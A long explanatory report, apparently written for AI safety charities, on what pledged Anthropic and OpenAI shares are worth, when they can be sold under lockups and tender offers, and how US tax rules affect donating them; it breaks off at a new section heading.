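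Prepayment also doesn't give a charity a second source of income. Pacific Standard, an American magazine, got most of its $3.5 million annual budget from the publisher SAGE and its controlling owner, Sara Miller McCune. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, McCune abruptly shut the magazine in 2019. Three years of prepaid grants would have given the editors time to look for other backers, though they might not have looked very hard while the money lasted.

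FAR.AI has several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, which protects it well if one of them changes its priorities. This offers less protection against a fall in AI stocks, because the AI Safety Fund is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. To judge how safe its income is, a charity should ask each funder what it owns and how many months of promised grants it holds in cash.

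## What lab shares are worth to a charity

A charity that asks its funders what they own will usually get a dollar figure. For lab shares, that figure depends on which of several prices the funder used, and the shares may never produce that much cash.

### Several prices for one company

A private company's best-known valuation comes from its latest funding round, in which investors buy newly issued shares. It is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares, and it can include or exclude the new cash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion before the new money, or $965 billion after it. Existing shareholders did not gain from the extra $65 billion, because the company had more cash but also more shares.

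Funding-round prices go out of date quickly. On May 22, Anthropic's last public valuation was still $380 billion, but the company was already seeking money at around $900 billion (Garfinkle, 2026, *‘A pressure cooker ready to explode’*). A donor who relied on the older figure would have understated the value of her shares by more than half.

In tender offers, staff often sell ordinary shares at close to the price of the last funding round. For a donor, the tender price is better evidence of value than the round price, because a buyer has paid it for the kind of share she owns.

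A tax appraisal usually gives a lower figure. Under section 409A of the US tax code, staff can face heavy taxes if their company grants them options to buy shares for less than fair value. Private companies therefore hire an appraiser to value their ordinary shares, normally at least once a year. The appraiser estimates the value of the whole company, divides it among the classes of share according to their rights, and applies a discount because the shares are hard to sell. A low appraisal benefits the company because it lets staff buy shares cheaply, so the appraisal may understate what a charity would receive. Donors who want a tax deduction need a separate appraisal.

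Brokers also quote prices for private shares that holders want to sell to outsiders. These quotes change quickly with news, but they don't show that anyone has bought shares at that price. Garfinkle found that some people were willing to wire hundreds of thousands of dollars to a broker for Anthropic stock without checking that the shares were real.

A listing gives a company's shares a single public price, but estimates of what the company is worth can still differ widely. In October the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The broker Canaccord had a target of $135 a share, or roughly $2.5 trillion for the company, while the stock was trading below $83 (Moadel (2026), *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). The higher estimate is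 about 17 times the lower one.

The value of a percentage stake also depends on which shares are counted. At midday on November 19, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a price of $96, a market value of $1.27 trillion and 7.58 billion shares outstanding. At that price, 7.58 billion shares are worth only $728 billion, so the count probably left out some classes of share. The market value corresponds to about 13 billion shares, and a fully diluted count, which adds shares that staff and others have a right to receive, comes to about 18 billion. On these three counts, 5% of Anthropic was worth $36 billion, $64 billion or $86 billion. A charity can avoid the problem by asking how many shares a donor has pledged and multiplying by the price.

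### How far funding rounds overstate value

Investors in a funding round usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. The most common protection is the right, if the company is sold or closed, to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Headline valuations are calculated as if every share had these protections.

Suppose investors pay $100 million for 10% of a company, which gives it a headline valuation of $1 billion. The company is equally likely to end up worth $1.5 billion or $50 million. The investors receive $150 million in the good case and the whole $50 million in the bad one, so on average they get back what they paid. But the company is worth only $775 million on average. An employee who owns 1% in ordinary shares has $10 million on paper. She will receive either $15 million or nothing, so her stake is worth $7.5 million.

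Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, estimated this gap for 135 US unicorns, private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. They took the rights of each class of share from legal filings and valued the classes with an option-pricing model, which treats each class as a claim on the company's uncertain future worth. A company's fair value was the one at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid for them. Headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%, so an employee's stock at a typical unicorn was worth about 36% less than its paper value.

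For example, the payments company Square sold shares in 2014 at $15.46 each, a headline valuation of $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 of stock per share when it went public. It went public a year later at $9 a share, so each of the buyers' shares converted into about two ordinary shares. An employee's ordinary share was worth $9, 42% less than the buyers had paid per share.

This correction matters little for Anthropic now, because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones at a listing. It could matter for OpenAI, depending on what its recent investors negotiated. Investors' right to get their money back is worth less when the company is worth far more than they put in, so the average correction for unicorns may be too large for a company of OpenAI's size.

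A valuation can also be too high for ordinary shares on the day of the round but far below the company's valuation months later. If Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February had been overstated by the average 48%, its fair value would have been about $257 billion. Nine months later, investors bought shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation.

### Discounts for shares that cannot be sold

Buyers normally pay less for shares they can't resell for some time. Silber (1991), in *Discounts on Restricted Stock*, studied 69 cases in which listed companies privately sold shares that buyers could not freely resell for two years. The average discount to the market price was about 34%. Part of that discount may have compensated buyers for investigating small or struggling companies, so it probably overstates the cost of the delay itself.

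Another method treats the restriction as the loss of an option. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and therefore protects her if the price falls. If a stock has a volatility of 70%, a six-month put at today's price costs about 20% of the share's value, ignoring interest. The estimated discount depends on what the holder would have done if she had been free to sell:

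| What the holder would otherwise have done | Discount for a six-month restriction |
|---|---|
| Sold at an arbitrary time, with no skill | 11% |
| Kept the share but bought protection at today's price | 20% |
| Sold at the highest price of the six months | 46% |

The first row uses a formula by Finnerty (2012), and the last uses the upper limit from *How Much Can Marketability Affect Security Values?* (Longstaff 1995), which assumes the holder would otherwise sell at the peak price. Nobody can do that reliably, so 11% to 20% is a more reasonable range for a donor facing a six-month lockup.

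The discount is a real loss only if somebody sells or borrows against the shares early. A charity that waits receives the market price on the day it sells, which may be higher or lower than today's. Taking off 20% for the delay and also budgeting for a fall in price partly counts the same risk twice, because much of the discount is compensation for the risk of that fall.

### How Anthropic's pledge totals move

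TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at roughly $95 a share. The estimate combines the Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the company's match. The total was about $144 billion at $87.64 a share and $136 billion at the $83 listing price, as Canelakes calculated. All three figures correspond to about 1.64 billion shares, so each $10 change in the share price changes the total by roughly $16 billion.

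| Date | Share price | Value of the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 (listing price) | $83.00 | $136 billion |
| November 19 (close) | $97.17 | $159 billion |
| November 23 (close) | $87.64 | $144 billion |
| November 24 (close) | $81.91 | $134 billion |
| November 30 (close) | $106.45 | $175 billion |
| December 3 (close) | $121.04 | $199 billion |

The November 24 price comes from 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026), and the November 30 price from AiSeek. Reports conflict on the December 3 close. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives $119.68, but it appeared at about 1 p.m. in New York, three hours before trading normally ends. Two 每日经济新闻 articles on the next morning's trading both imply a close of $121.04. *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026) reports the stock up 2.39% at $123.93, and *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026)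 reports it later that morning down 5.45% at $114.44.

The commitments gained about $64 billion in value between the closes on November 24 and December 3. On December 4 they lost about $16 billion within the first 17 minutes of trading, as the stock fell from a high of $124.17 to $114.44.

That high was 33 cents below $124.50, the reported trigger for the first possible addition to the Public Benefit Fund. The addition would be worth about $45 billion, so the total could jump if the price passes $124.50.

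TechCrunch's estimate leaves out the co-founders' pledges, which cover another 1.35 billion shares and were worth $163 billion at the December 3 close. With them included, a $10 change in the share price changes the total by about $30 billion. The estimate also leaves out gifts that Anthropic has announced in dollars, such as $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in charities. These gifts are far smaller, but a fall in the share price doesn't automatically reduce them.

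The total is incomplete, and it is also too broad a measure for AI safety charities, because more than half of it belongs to the Public Benefit Fund, which has given them little reason to expect grants. The employees' pledges and the match come to about 800 million shares, so the value of the pool most likely to help these charities changes by about $8 billion for every $10 change in the share price.

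### The OpenAI Foundation's unlisted stake

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 of its holdings.

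That comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI completed its restructuring only in late October. But the stake produces little cash by itself. OpenAI's nonprofit reported gross receipts of $691,271 on its 2024 tax return. To give away even 1% of its holdings in a year, the foundation would need about $1.7 billion, 40 times what it granted in 2025. Unless OpenAI or another donor gave it cash, it would have to borrow or find buyers for unlisted shares.

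The share rights are even further from becoming grants. When OpenAI restructured, it said the foundation would receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. If those are the rights included in the valuation, about a sixth of the $167 billion cannot fund grants until around 2040, if ever.

The equity figure also depends on the valuation. If the foundation owned 26% of OpenAI, a $140.2 billion stake implies that the company was worth about $540 billion. By June its last valuation was $730 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $190 billion. New shares sold to investors may have reduced the foundation's percentage since then.

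Changes in fair-value estimates can affect a company's reported results more than its ordinary business does. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and a $41.55 billion change in the estimated fair value of convertible interests and warrants, which are rights to acquire shares (The Deep Dive, 2026).

Revenue reports in autumn 2026 show how uncertain an outside valuation of OpenAI can be. In September, many outlets reported that the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $70 billion. Axios (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the real figure was about $50 billion. An analyst who valued the company at ten times revenue would have to lower the estimate from $700 billion to $500 billion, and the estimate for the foundation's 26% stake from $182 billion to $130 billion.

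That would probably be an overreaction. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, while the lower one did not. The correction did not reduce OpenAI's cash. Analysts comparing the two companies should count partner sales the same way for both, or OpenAI will look smaller than it is.

The news in December was more serious. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter. At a valuation of $730 billion, investors were paying almost 15 times that revenue, which makes sense only if they expect rapid growth. If they cut the valuation by the same 20%, the foundation's stake would lose about $38 billion.

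Nobody recalculates the value of the foundation's stake every day, but the share prices of some listed companies give some indication of how it might move. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one day in Tokyo, partly because of the revenue report (Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026)). SoftBank owns many other things, so its shares are a rough guide at best. A foundation whose accounts show the same value all year may still be taking as much risk as one whose stock price swings daily.

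### From paper value to spendable value

Suppose a group of Anthropic employees has pledged shares, and the company's match brings the total to one million shares. At $120 each, they are worth $120 million on paper. The table shows what happens to that $120 million over a fairly bad year.

| Step | Assumption | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Paper value | One million shares at $120 | $120.0 million |
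| Dilution | The company gives staff new shares equal to 3% of the existing total | $116.5 million |
| Price change | The value of the whole company falls 30% | $81.6 million |
| Selling cost | Fees and a lower price for a large sale take 4% | $78.3 million |
| Unfulfilled pledges | Donors keep 20% of the pledged shares | $62.6 million |

Charities receive about 52% of the paper value.

A forecast of the whole company's value has to be adjusted for dilution, but a forecast of the share price doesn't, because the price already reflects the dilution that investors expect. Anthropic's valuation rose about 55% between its last private round and its listing, but its share price rose only about 40%, from roughly $59 to $83, because there were more shares by then. New shares sold at a fair price don't harm existing holders, since the company receives cash for them, but shares given to staff bring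 in no cash.

At 70% volatility, a stock falls by at least the assumed 30% in roughly a third of years, and by at least 60% in about one year in ten. The cost of selling rises with the size of the sale. An employee selling a few thousand shares would pay almost nothing, while a fund selling tens of millions at once could push the price down by more than 4%.

The assumption about pledges is the least certain, and because of the match, a broken pledge can cost charities more than the donor's own shares. With the same dilution and selling cost, the spendable value varies widely:

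| Change in the company's value | Donors keep 10% | Donors keep 20% | Donors keep 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 60% | $40m | $36m | $27m |
| Falls 30% | $70m | $63m | $47m |
| No change | $101m | $89m | $67m |
| Rises 50% | $151m | $134m | $101m |

Dilution and selling costs together take only about 7%, so a charity learns more by asking whether the pledge is binding and when the donor plans to sell. The two larger risks, that the donor gives less than she pledged and that the shares fall before she sells, may also be connected. A donor who has lost more than half her wealth may keep more of what remains. Charities would then receive $27 million, rather than the $36 million they would get if she kept the usual 20%.

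Even the $62.6 million in the first table is for all causes, and there is no deadline for granting it to charities. If half of it goes to AI safety and the donor-advised funds holding it pay out a fifth in the first year, safety charities would receive about $6.3 million that year. A charity that hopes for a tenth of those grants should then budget for about $600,000, rather than $12 million, which is a tenth of the $120 million in the announcement.

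## When lab shares can be sold

Charities also need to know when the money could arrive. Before November, Anthropic decided when its staff could sell shares and how many. Since the listing, those sales have instead followed a timetable that runs to November 2027. OpenAI's staff still depend on sales their company arranges.

### Sales before the listing

While Anthropic was private, its board had to approve every transfer of its shares. In May the company warned that it would treat any unapproved sale as void, and named eight trading platforms in the warning, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Two of them, Hiive and Forge, replied that they handle only sales the issuing company has approved. Most start-ups have similar rules. Anthropic's contracts reportedly also banned loans secured by the shares, so a donor who wanted cash had to wait for the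 company to organise a sale.

Anthropic's first employee share sale was a buyback in 2025, in which the company itself bought the shares. McKay reports in *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* that current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their holdings, up to $2 million each. Someone with $5 million of stock could therefore sell $1 million, and the $2 million limit restricted anyone with more than $10 million. The price was $56.09 a share, which is not comparable with the $83 listing price. The company had only about 1.1 billion shares at the time of the buyback and 18 billion at the listing, so it must have split its stock in between.

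Outside investors bought the shares in Anthropic's February 2026 tender offer. The price was based on the company's $350 billion value before the new money from that month's funding round, so it was below the $380 billion headline valuation (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026)). Investors had lined up as much as $6 billion, but staff sold less, and some buyers could spend only a fraction of what they had set aside (SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026)). Annualized revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April, and many employees expected a listing at a higher price.

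The $5 billion figure for staff sales and the $250 million cap on sales by their donor-advised funds (DAFs) come from the adviser who forecast 80% growth in March. The adviser also reported a limit of $10 million per person before tax, which means at least 500 people must have sold. The adviser did not know whether Anthropic or the DAF provider had set the cap. Outsiders can't check the account because it rests partly on private information. If it is right, investors had up to $750 million left to spend, three times what the DAFs sold, and charities missed out because of an administrative rule rather than a shortage of buyers.

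### What the lockup allows

In August Anthropic was considering longer lockups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. It settled on the usual maximum of 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for its co-founders. It also let a few holders sell in the offering itself, which SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras did not allow in their listings this year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

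The restrictions end in stages. On the first day of trading, current and former staff, along with non-founder directors and officers, could sell up to 315 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the limit was 10% of the group's locked securities, which implies the group holds about 3.2 billion shares. At that day's closing price, 315 million shares were worth $30.6 billion, nearly six times what staff and their DAFs reportedly raised in the February tender. No public record yet shows how many they sold.

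The next release is on December 15. The table uses the final prospectus figures in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The table's last column starts from the 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering. Every figure is a maximum.

| Date | Newly released shares | Total free to trade |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | 315 million | 1.44 billion |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion |
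| January 5, 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion |

After that, more shares can be sold roughly every two weeks following each set of results. Companies often tie releases to results so that outside buyers have recent financial figures before insiders sell. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that staff may receive later through options and stock awards. That is nearly all the shares that Anthropic and its shareholders did not sell in the offering, so shares that DAFs already owned are probably locked up too.

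For most holders, the lockup ends by May 17, 2027, and could end sooner, after first-quarter results. The co-founders can sell some of their shares around the same time. They must wait to sell the rest until after third-quarter results, or until November 18, 2027 at the latest, as Canelakes reports.

Pollard reports that for many employees the lockup covers gifts as well as sales. Lockup agreements at other companies often permit gifts if the recipient accepts the same restriction. A rule like that would let donors commit irrevocably now, though the cash would still come later. Currently, an employee who has pledged shares but not transferred them has until spring to change her mind. In March, the adviser guessed that donors had transferred only about 1% of the stock meant for DAFs.

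| Pool | First chance of cash | Lockup ends by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's own shares | November 19, 2026, for up to 10% | May 17, 2027 |
| Staff pledges and the company match | Spring 2027 for most of the shares | May 17, 2027 |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | Around May 17, 2027, for a portion | November 18, 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | No date announced | No date announced |
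| Moskovitz and Tuna's former Anthropic stake | Undisclosed | May 17, 2027, if the usual terms apply |
| OpenAI staff and the OpenAI Foundation | Next tender offer or private sale | No listing before 2027 |

The Class N stock in the match has no public market of its own, but that shouldn't add a delay, since it generally converts to Class A when it is sold.

### Why the price can fall when a lockup ends

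Field and Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, examined 1,948 US lockups. Over the three days around the end of a lockup, the average stock returned 1.5% less than market movements would predict. Trading volume rose about 40% and stayed higher. Both effects were much larger at companies backed by venture capital funds, which sold more aggressively than executives did.

*Venture Capital and IPO Lockup Expiration* (Bradley, Jordan and colleagues, 2001) found the same pattern among 2,529 companies. The losses were concentrated in venture-backed companies, and among those they were largest for technology firms and stocks that had risen most since listing. Anthropic is a venture-backed technology firm, and its shares closed on December 3 at 46% above their listing price. A fall somewhat larger than 1.5% would therefore be unsurprising.

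The price falls are surprising because everyone knows the dates in advance. Investors who expected a fall on December 15 should sell earlier, which would lower the price before then. One explanation is that insiders sell more than the market expected. Another is that the few shares available after a listing go to the most optimistic buyers. When the supply grows from 1.4 billion shares to 4.5 billion, some of the extra shares have to go to people who think the company is worth less. The larger supply also makes it easier for investors who expect a fall to borrow shares and sell them short.

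Facebook's 2012 listing shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a single release of shares. Its lockup also ended in stages. In August, the stock fell 6% on the day about 270 million shares became available to sell. In November, it rose about 13% after a release of roughly 800 million shares, probably because investors had feared heavier selling.

Cerebras, an AI company that listed this year, has disappointed employees who kept their stock. Its shares fell sharply in the six months after listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Other AI stocks also fell in the autumn, so it is unclear how much insiders' sales contributed to the drop.

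Several large lockup expiries could affect more than one company. Ofek and Richardson (2003) argued in *DotCom Mania* that a wave of expiring lockups helped to end the internet bubble in 2000 by letting pessimistic insiders sell into a market that optimists had dominated. EconoTimes reports that Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned before Anthropic's listing that the end of insiders' lockups could contribute to a broader market correction. A safety donor who holds other AI stocks could also lose money on them in such a correction.

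For one donor, though, the average lockup effect is small compared with the ordinary risk of waiting. A 1.5% fall from $121 would cost about $1.80 a share, or $1.5 billion across the 800 million shares in the employees' pledges and the match. At 70% volatility, Anthropic's stock typically moves by 4.4% in a day and by almost 50% over six months. So an employee who wants to diversify has little reason to delay a May sale just because many colleagues may be selling too.

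### How long an orderly sale would take

Large holders usually spread their sales over time to avoid pushing the price down. A common rule of thumb is to sell no more than about a tenth of each day's trading volume. On Anthropic's first day, investors traded 857 million shares, equal to three quarters of the offering. Volume is normally far higher on the first day than later. Daily volume at large listed companies is often 1% of outstanding shares or less, which for Anthropic's 13.4 billion outstanding shares would be at most 134 million.

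The table shows how many trading days each charitable pool would need to sell its shares at a tenth of daily trading volume. A year has about 252 trading days.

| Pool | At first-day volume (857 million) | At 1% of the company (134 million) | At 0.5% (67 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pledges and match, 800 million shares | 9 | 60 | 119 |
| Co-founders' pledges, 1.35 billion | 16 | 101 | 201 |
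| Public Benefit Fund, 847 million | 10 | 63 | 126 |
| All three together | 35 | 224 | 447 |

At the middle volume, employees' DAFs could sell all their shares within about three months of the end of the lockup, by the middle of August. Selling the shares in all three pools would take almost 11 months at that volume and more than 21 months at the lowest volume.

Charities will be selling alongside other shareholders. Selling a quarter of all 15.5 billion locked shares would take 289 trading days if the holders kept their combined sales to a tenth of the middle volume. The charitable pools would share that limit with venture funds, business partners and employees selling for themselves.

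Traders also use a rough formula for how far a large sale moves the price:

fall in price ≈ daily volatility × √(shares sold ÷ daily volume)

With volatility of 4.4% and volume of 134 million shares, selling the 800 million shares in the staff pool would lower the price by about 11% by the end of the sale. The average share would lose less, because the early shares would sell nearer the original price. An engineer selling 10,000 shares would move the price by about 0.04%. The 11% is only a rough estimate, because most evidence for the formula comes from much smaller sales. The fall would probably be smaller if the DAFs announced a fixed schedule beforehand, since buyers would know that the sellers were not acting on bad news about the company.

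Banks can also sell a large block of shares at once, usually at a discount to the market price. Anthropic's offering placed 1.127 billion shares in a single sale, more than the whole staff pool, but it followed months of preparation and marketing. Hundreds of employees with separate accounts would need someone to organise a joint sale and persuade them all to sell at the same time.

### OpenAI's later listing

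OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but will not list this year. Chief executive Sam Altman said in September that concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company could list in 2027 or later but has given no target date.

If OpenAI listed at the end of June 2027 with a 180-day lockup, most staff could sell around the end of that year. If it listed in December 2027, they could sell around the middle of 2028. A donor who had expected OpenAI to list this autumn might have planned on having cash in spring 2027. Her gifts would now arrive at least eight months late, and more than a year late if the company waits until December.

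A charity that had already hired staff based on her plans would have to pay their salaries in the meantime. If it spends $6 million a year and has $3 million in the bank, its reserve would run out six months into a 12-month delay. The delay also makes the field more dependent on one company, because for at least the next year most of the new money from lab equity will come from Anthropic shares.

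Until OpenAI lists its shares, tender offers are the main way for its staff to turn them into cash. Staff had sold about $2.7 billion of shares by spring 2025, McKay reports, and sold another $6.6 billion that October at a valuation of $500 billion. But the company decides when each tender takes place, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

A tender also needs willing buyers. In June, Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI's latest valuation as $852 billion, which probably includes new cash that the $730 billion figure leaves out. It also mentioned reports that OpenAI's shares were less in demand than Anthropic's. If December's revenue news has weakened demand further, OpenAI may have to accept a lower price or a smaller sale.

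Donating the shares doesn't make them easier to sell. Employees of a private company normally need its permission to transfer stock to a charity, and the charity must then wait for a tender offer that it is allowed to join. The reported $250 million cap at Anthropic shows that a company can let employees sell billions of dollars in shares while their donor-advised funds sell very little.

The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position than an individual employee because it appoints the company's board. To grant 1% of its holdings in a year, it would need about $1.7 billion, roughly a quarter of what staff sold in October 2025. It could raise that in a tender or a private sale without waiting for a listing. If the tender had a fixed size, though, employees, including those who plan to donate the proceeds, could sell less.

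### From the sale to the grant

A DAF can sell listed shares within days of receiving them if they carry no sale restrictions, and many providers do so as a matter of policy. The donor then has no deadline for recommending grants. US DAFs pay out on average somewhat more than a fifth of their assets a year, but some accounts empty quickly while others make no grants for years.

Suppose an employee's DAF sells its Anthropic shares in June 2027, grants a fifth of the money immediately and then grants a fifth of what remains each year. If the balance earns nothing, charities will have received 49% of the money after three yearly rounds of grants and 89% after ten. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance that safety money stops being useful, and that a useful dollar does equal good in every year. The DAF's grants would then do about 71% as much expected good as granting everything in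 June 2027. Investment returns would have to average about 11% a year to make up the difference.

Donors can set their own deadline for spending the money in a donor-advised fund. Anthropic's $50 million for Bay Area charities is in such a fund at the San Francisco Foundation, and the company has said the money is for use through 2027. The first grants, to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes, totaled $500,000, or 1% of the money. Without an end date, a fund could continue at that pace for decades.

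Opinions differ on how quickly Anthropic's staff will give. Adam Nash, chief executive of the DAF provider Daffy, told Pollard that he expects this younger generation to move faster because they see the effects of AI in their work. His company benefits if they open accounts, even if they don't make grants from them soon. The historian Benjamin Soskis also sees reasons for urgency, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

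The March adviser expected large-scale giving to begin three to nine months after a listing, which would be between February and August 2027. The lockup makes the later part of that range more likely. The first grants will probably go to charities that donors already know, because assessing a new organisation can take months.

Funders with cash can act before the lockup ends. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing the prospect of much more funding for such work in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it wanted "to spend faster in response to these trends". Safety funders who cover grants until Anthropic donors can take over should allow for that money arriving late, because donors might not sell as soon as the listing and lockup dates allow.

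## What US tax and charity law allow

Even after the lockup ends, an early employee who sells her shares before donating may lose more than a third of the money to tax. Suppose she lives in California and owns $1 million of Anthropic stock that cost her almost nothing. Top earners pay 20% federal tax on gains from assets held for more than a year, plus 3.8% on investment income. California adds up to 13.3%. At the top combined rate of 37.1%, she would have about $629,000 left to give. If she gives the shares to a public charity or a donor-advised fund (DAF), the recipient can sell them tax-free and keep the full $1 million.

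She can usually also deduct her gift from her taxable income, which saves a top earner up to 35 cents of federal tax per dollar deducted. The table assumes she has enough income to use the whole deduction.

| | Sells, then gives the cash | Gives the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Charity receives | $629,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Federal tax saved by the deduction | $220,000 | $350,000 |
| Cost to her, compared with selling and keeping the cash | $409,000 | $279,000 |
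| Cost to her per dollar the charity receives | 65 cents | 28 cents |

The advantage is smaller for donors whose shares have gained less. Restricted stock units, a common form of pay at technology companies, count as income when the company delivers the shares, and the price that day becomes the shares' cost for tax purposes. If an employee received shares at $83 and sold them at $121 after more than a year, the tax would be about 12% of the proceeds. Because Texas has no state income tax, a donor there would keep $762,000 of the original $1 million.

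### What a donor can deduct

Under the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, donors can generally deduct the full market value of shares they have held for more than a year. If they have held the shares for a year or less, they can usually deduct only what they paid. In the guide's example, someone who buys stock for $800 and donates it five months later, when it is worth $1,000, can deduct $800.

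Donors can deduct the full value of stock given to a private foundation only if price quotations for it are readily available on an established securities market that day. Quotations from brokerage firms are not enough, according to ThinkAdvisor's *May an individual take a deduction for charitable contributions to private foundations* (2024). An OpenAI employee who gave her own foundation $1 million of shares that had cost her almost nothing could therefore deduct almost nothing, but if she gave them to a donor-advised fund, she could deduct the full $1 million. Anthropic's listing removed most of that difference for its shareholders. The IRS might still object to a full deduction for locked shares given to a foundation, because nobody can yet sell them at the quoted price.

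| Gift | Deduction | Yearly limit, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Cash to a public charity or DAF | Full amount | 60% |
| Shares held over a year, to a public charity or DAF | Market value | 30% |
| Shares held a year or less, to a public charity or DAF | Usually cost | 50% |
| Listed shares held over a year, to a private foundation | Market value | 20% |
| Unlisted shares held over a year, to a private foundation | Cost | 20% |

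A donor also can't deduct the full value of stock given to foundations once she and her family have given more than 10% of the company's stock. That limit should not affect Anthropic's co-founders. Each holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), less than 2% of the outstanding stock.

The income limits matter more. A donor can carry unused deductions forward for five years before they expire (ThinkAdvisor, *What are the income percentage ceilings that limit the income tax deduction*, 2024). Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and gives 10,000 shares worth $1.21 million to a DAF. She can deduct $150,000 a year, or 30% of her income, for six years. That totals $900,000, and she loses the deduction for the remaining $310,000.

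The deduction is a minor incentive for the co-founders, so the tax system gives them little reason to give quickly. Eighty percent of an average co-founder's stake was worth about $23 billion at the December 3 close. If that co-founder gave it all to a DAF and sold the remaining 20% for $5.8 billion, the 30% limit would cap the deduction at about $1.75 billion, or 7% of the gift.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in 2025, made charitable deductions slightly less valuable starting in 2026. Individuals can now deduct only the part of their annual giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025). The law also reduces top earners' itemized deductions by 2/37ths, so each deducted dollar saves them 35 cents rather than 37, according to Fredrikson's *Giving With Limits*.

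If a donor with an income of $2 million gives $500,000 of shares, she can deduct $490,000 and save $171,500, compared with $185,000 under the old rules. If the shares cost her almost nothing, she also avoids about $185,500 of tax on the gain, as she would have before the new law. Her total tax benefit is therefore only about 4% smaller. Because the 0.5% floor applies every year, one large gift saves her slightly more than smaller gifts spread over several years, provided it fits within the income limits.

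### Proving what the shares were worth

To deduct more than $10,000 for unlisted shares, a donor needs a qualified appraisal. If she claims more than $500,000, she must attach the appraisal to her tax return. The appraiser must have suitable training, regularly do such work for pay and charge a fee that does not depend on the appraised value. The appraisal can't be made more than 60 days before the gift. It must include the date of the gift, the valuation method and a statement that it was prepared for income tax purposes.

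The 409A valuation that a private company uses to price its staff's options doesn't meet these requirements. It can be almost a year old, and it doesn't cover a specific gift on the date it is made. The donor would have to commission a new appraisal, though the firm that prepared the 409A valuation could use much of the same data.

Listed shares that the owner can freely sell need no appraisal. Under IRS *Publication 561*, their value is the average of the highest and lowest prices on the day of the gift. If Anthropic's stock traded between $114.44 and $124.17 that day, each share would be valued at $119.31.

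Locked shares need an appraisal even if the company is listed, because federal rules do not treat stock as publicly traded when a restriction prevents its free sale. If the appraiser applied the 11% to 20% discount estimated earlier for a six-month restriction, the engineer's 10,000 shares would be worth $968,000 to $1.08 million for tax purposes, rather than $1.21 million. If she waited until the lockup ended, she could use the market price and avoid the appraiser's fee, but the price might have fallen by then.

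### When a gift comes too late

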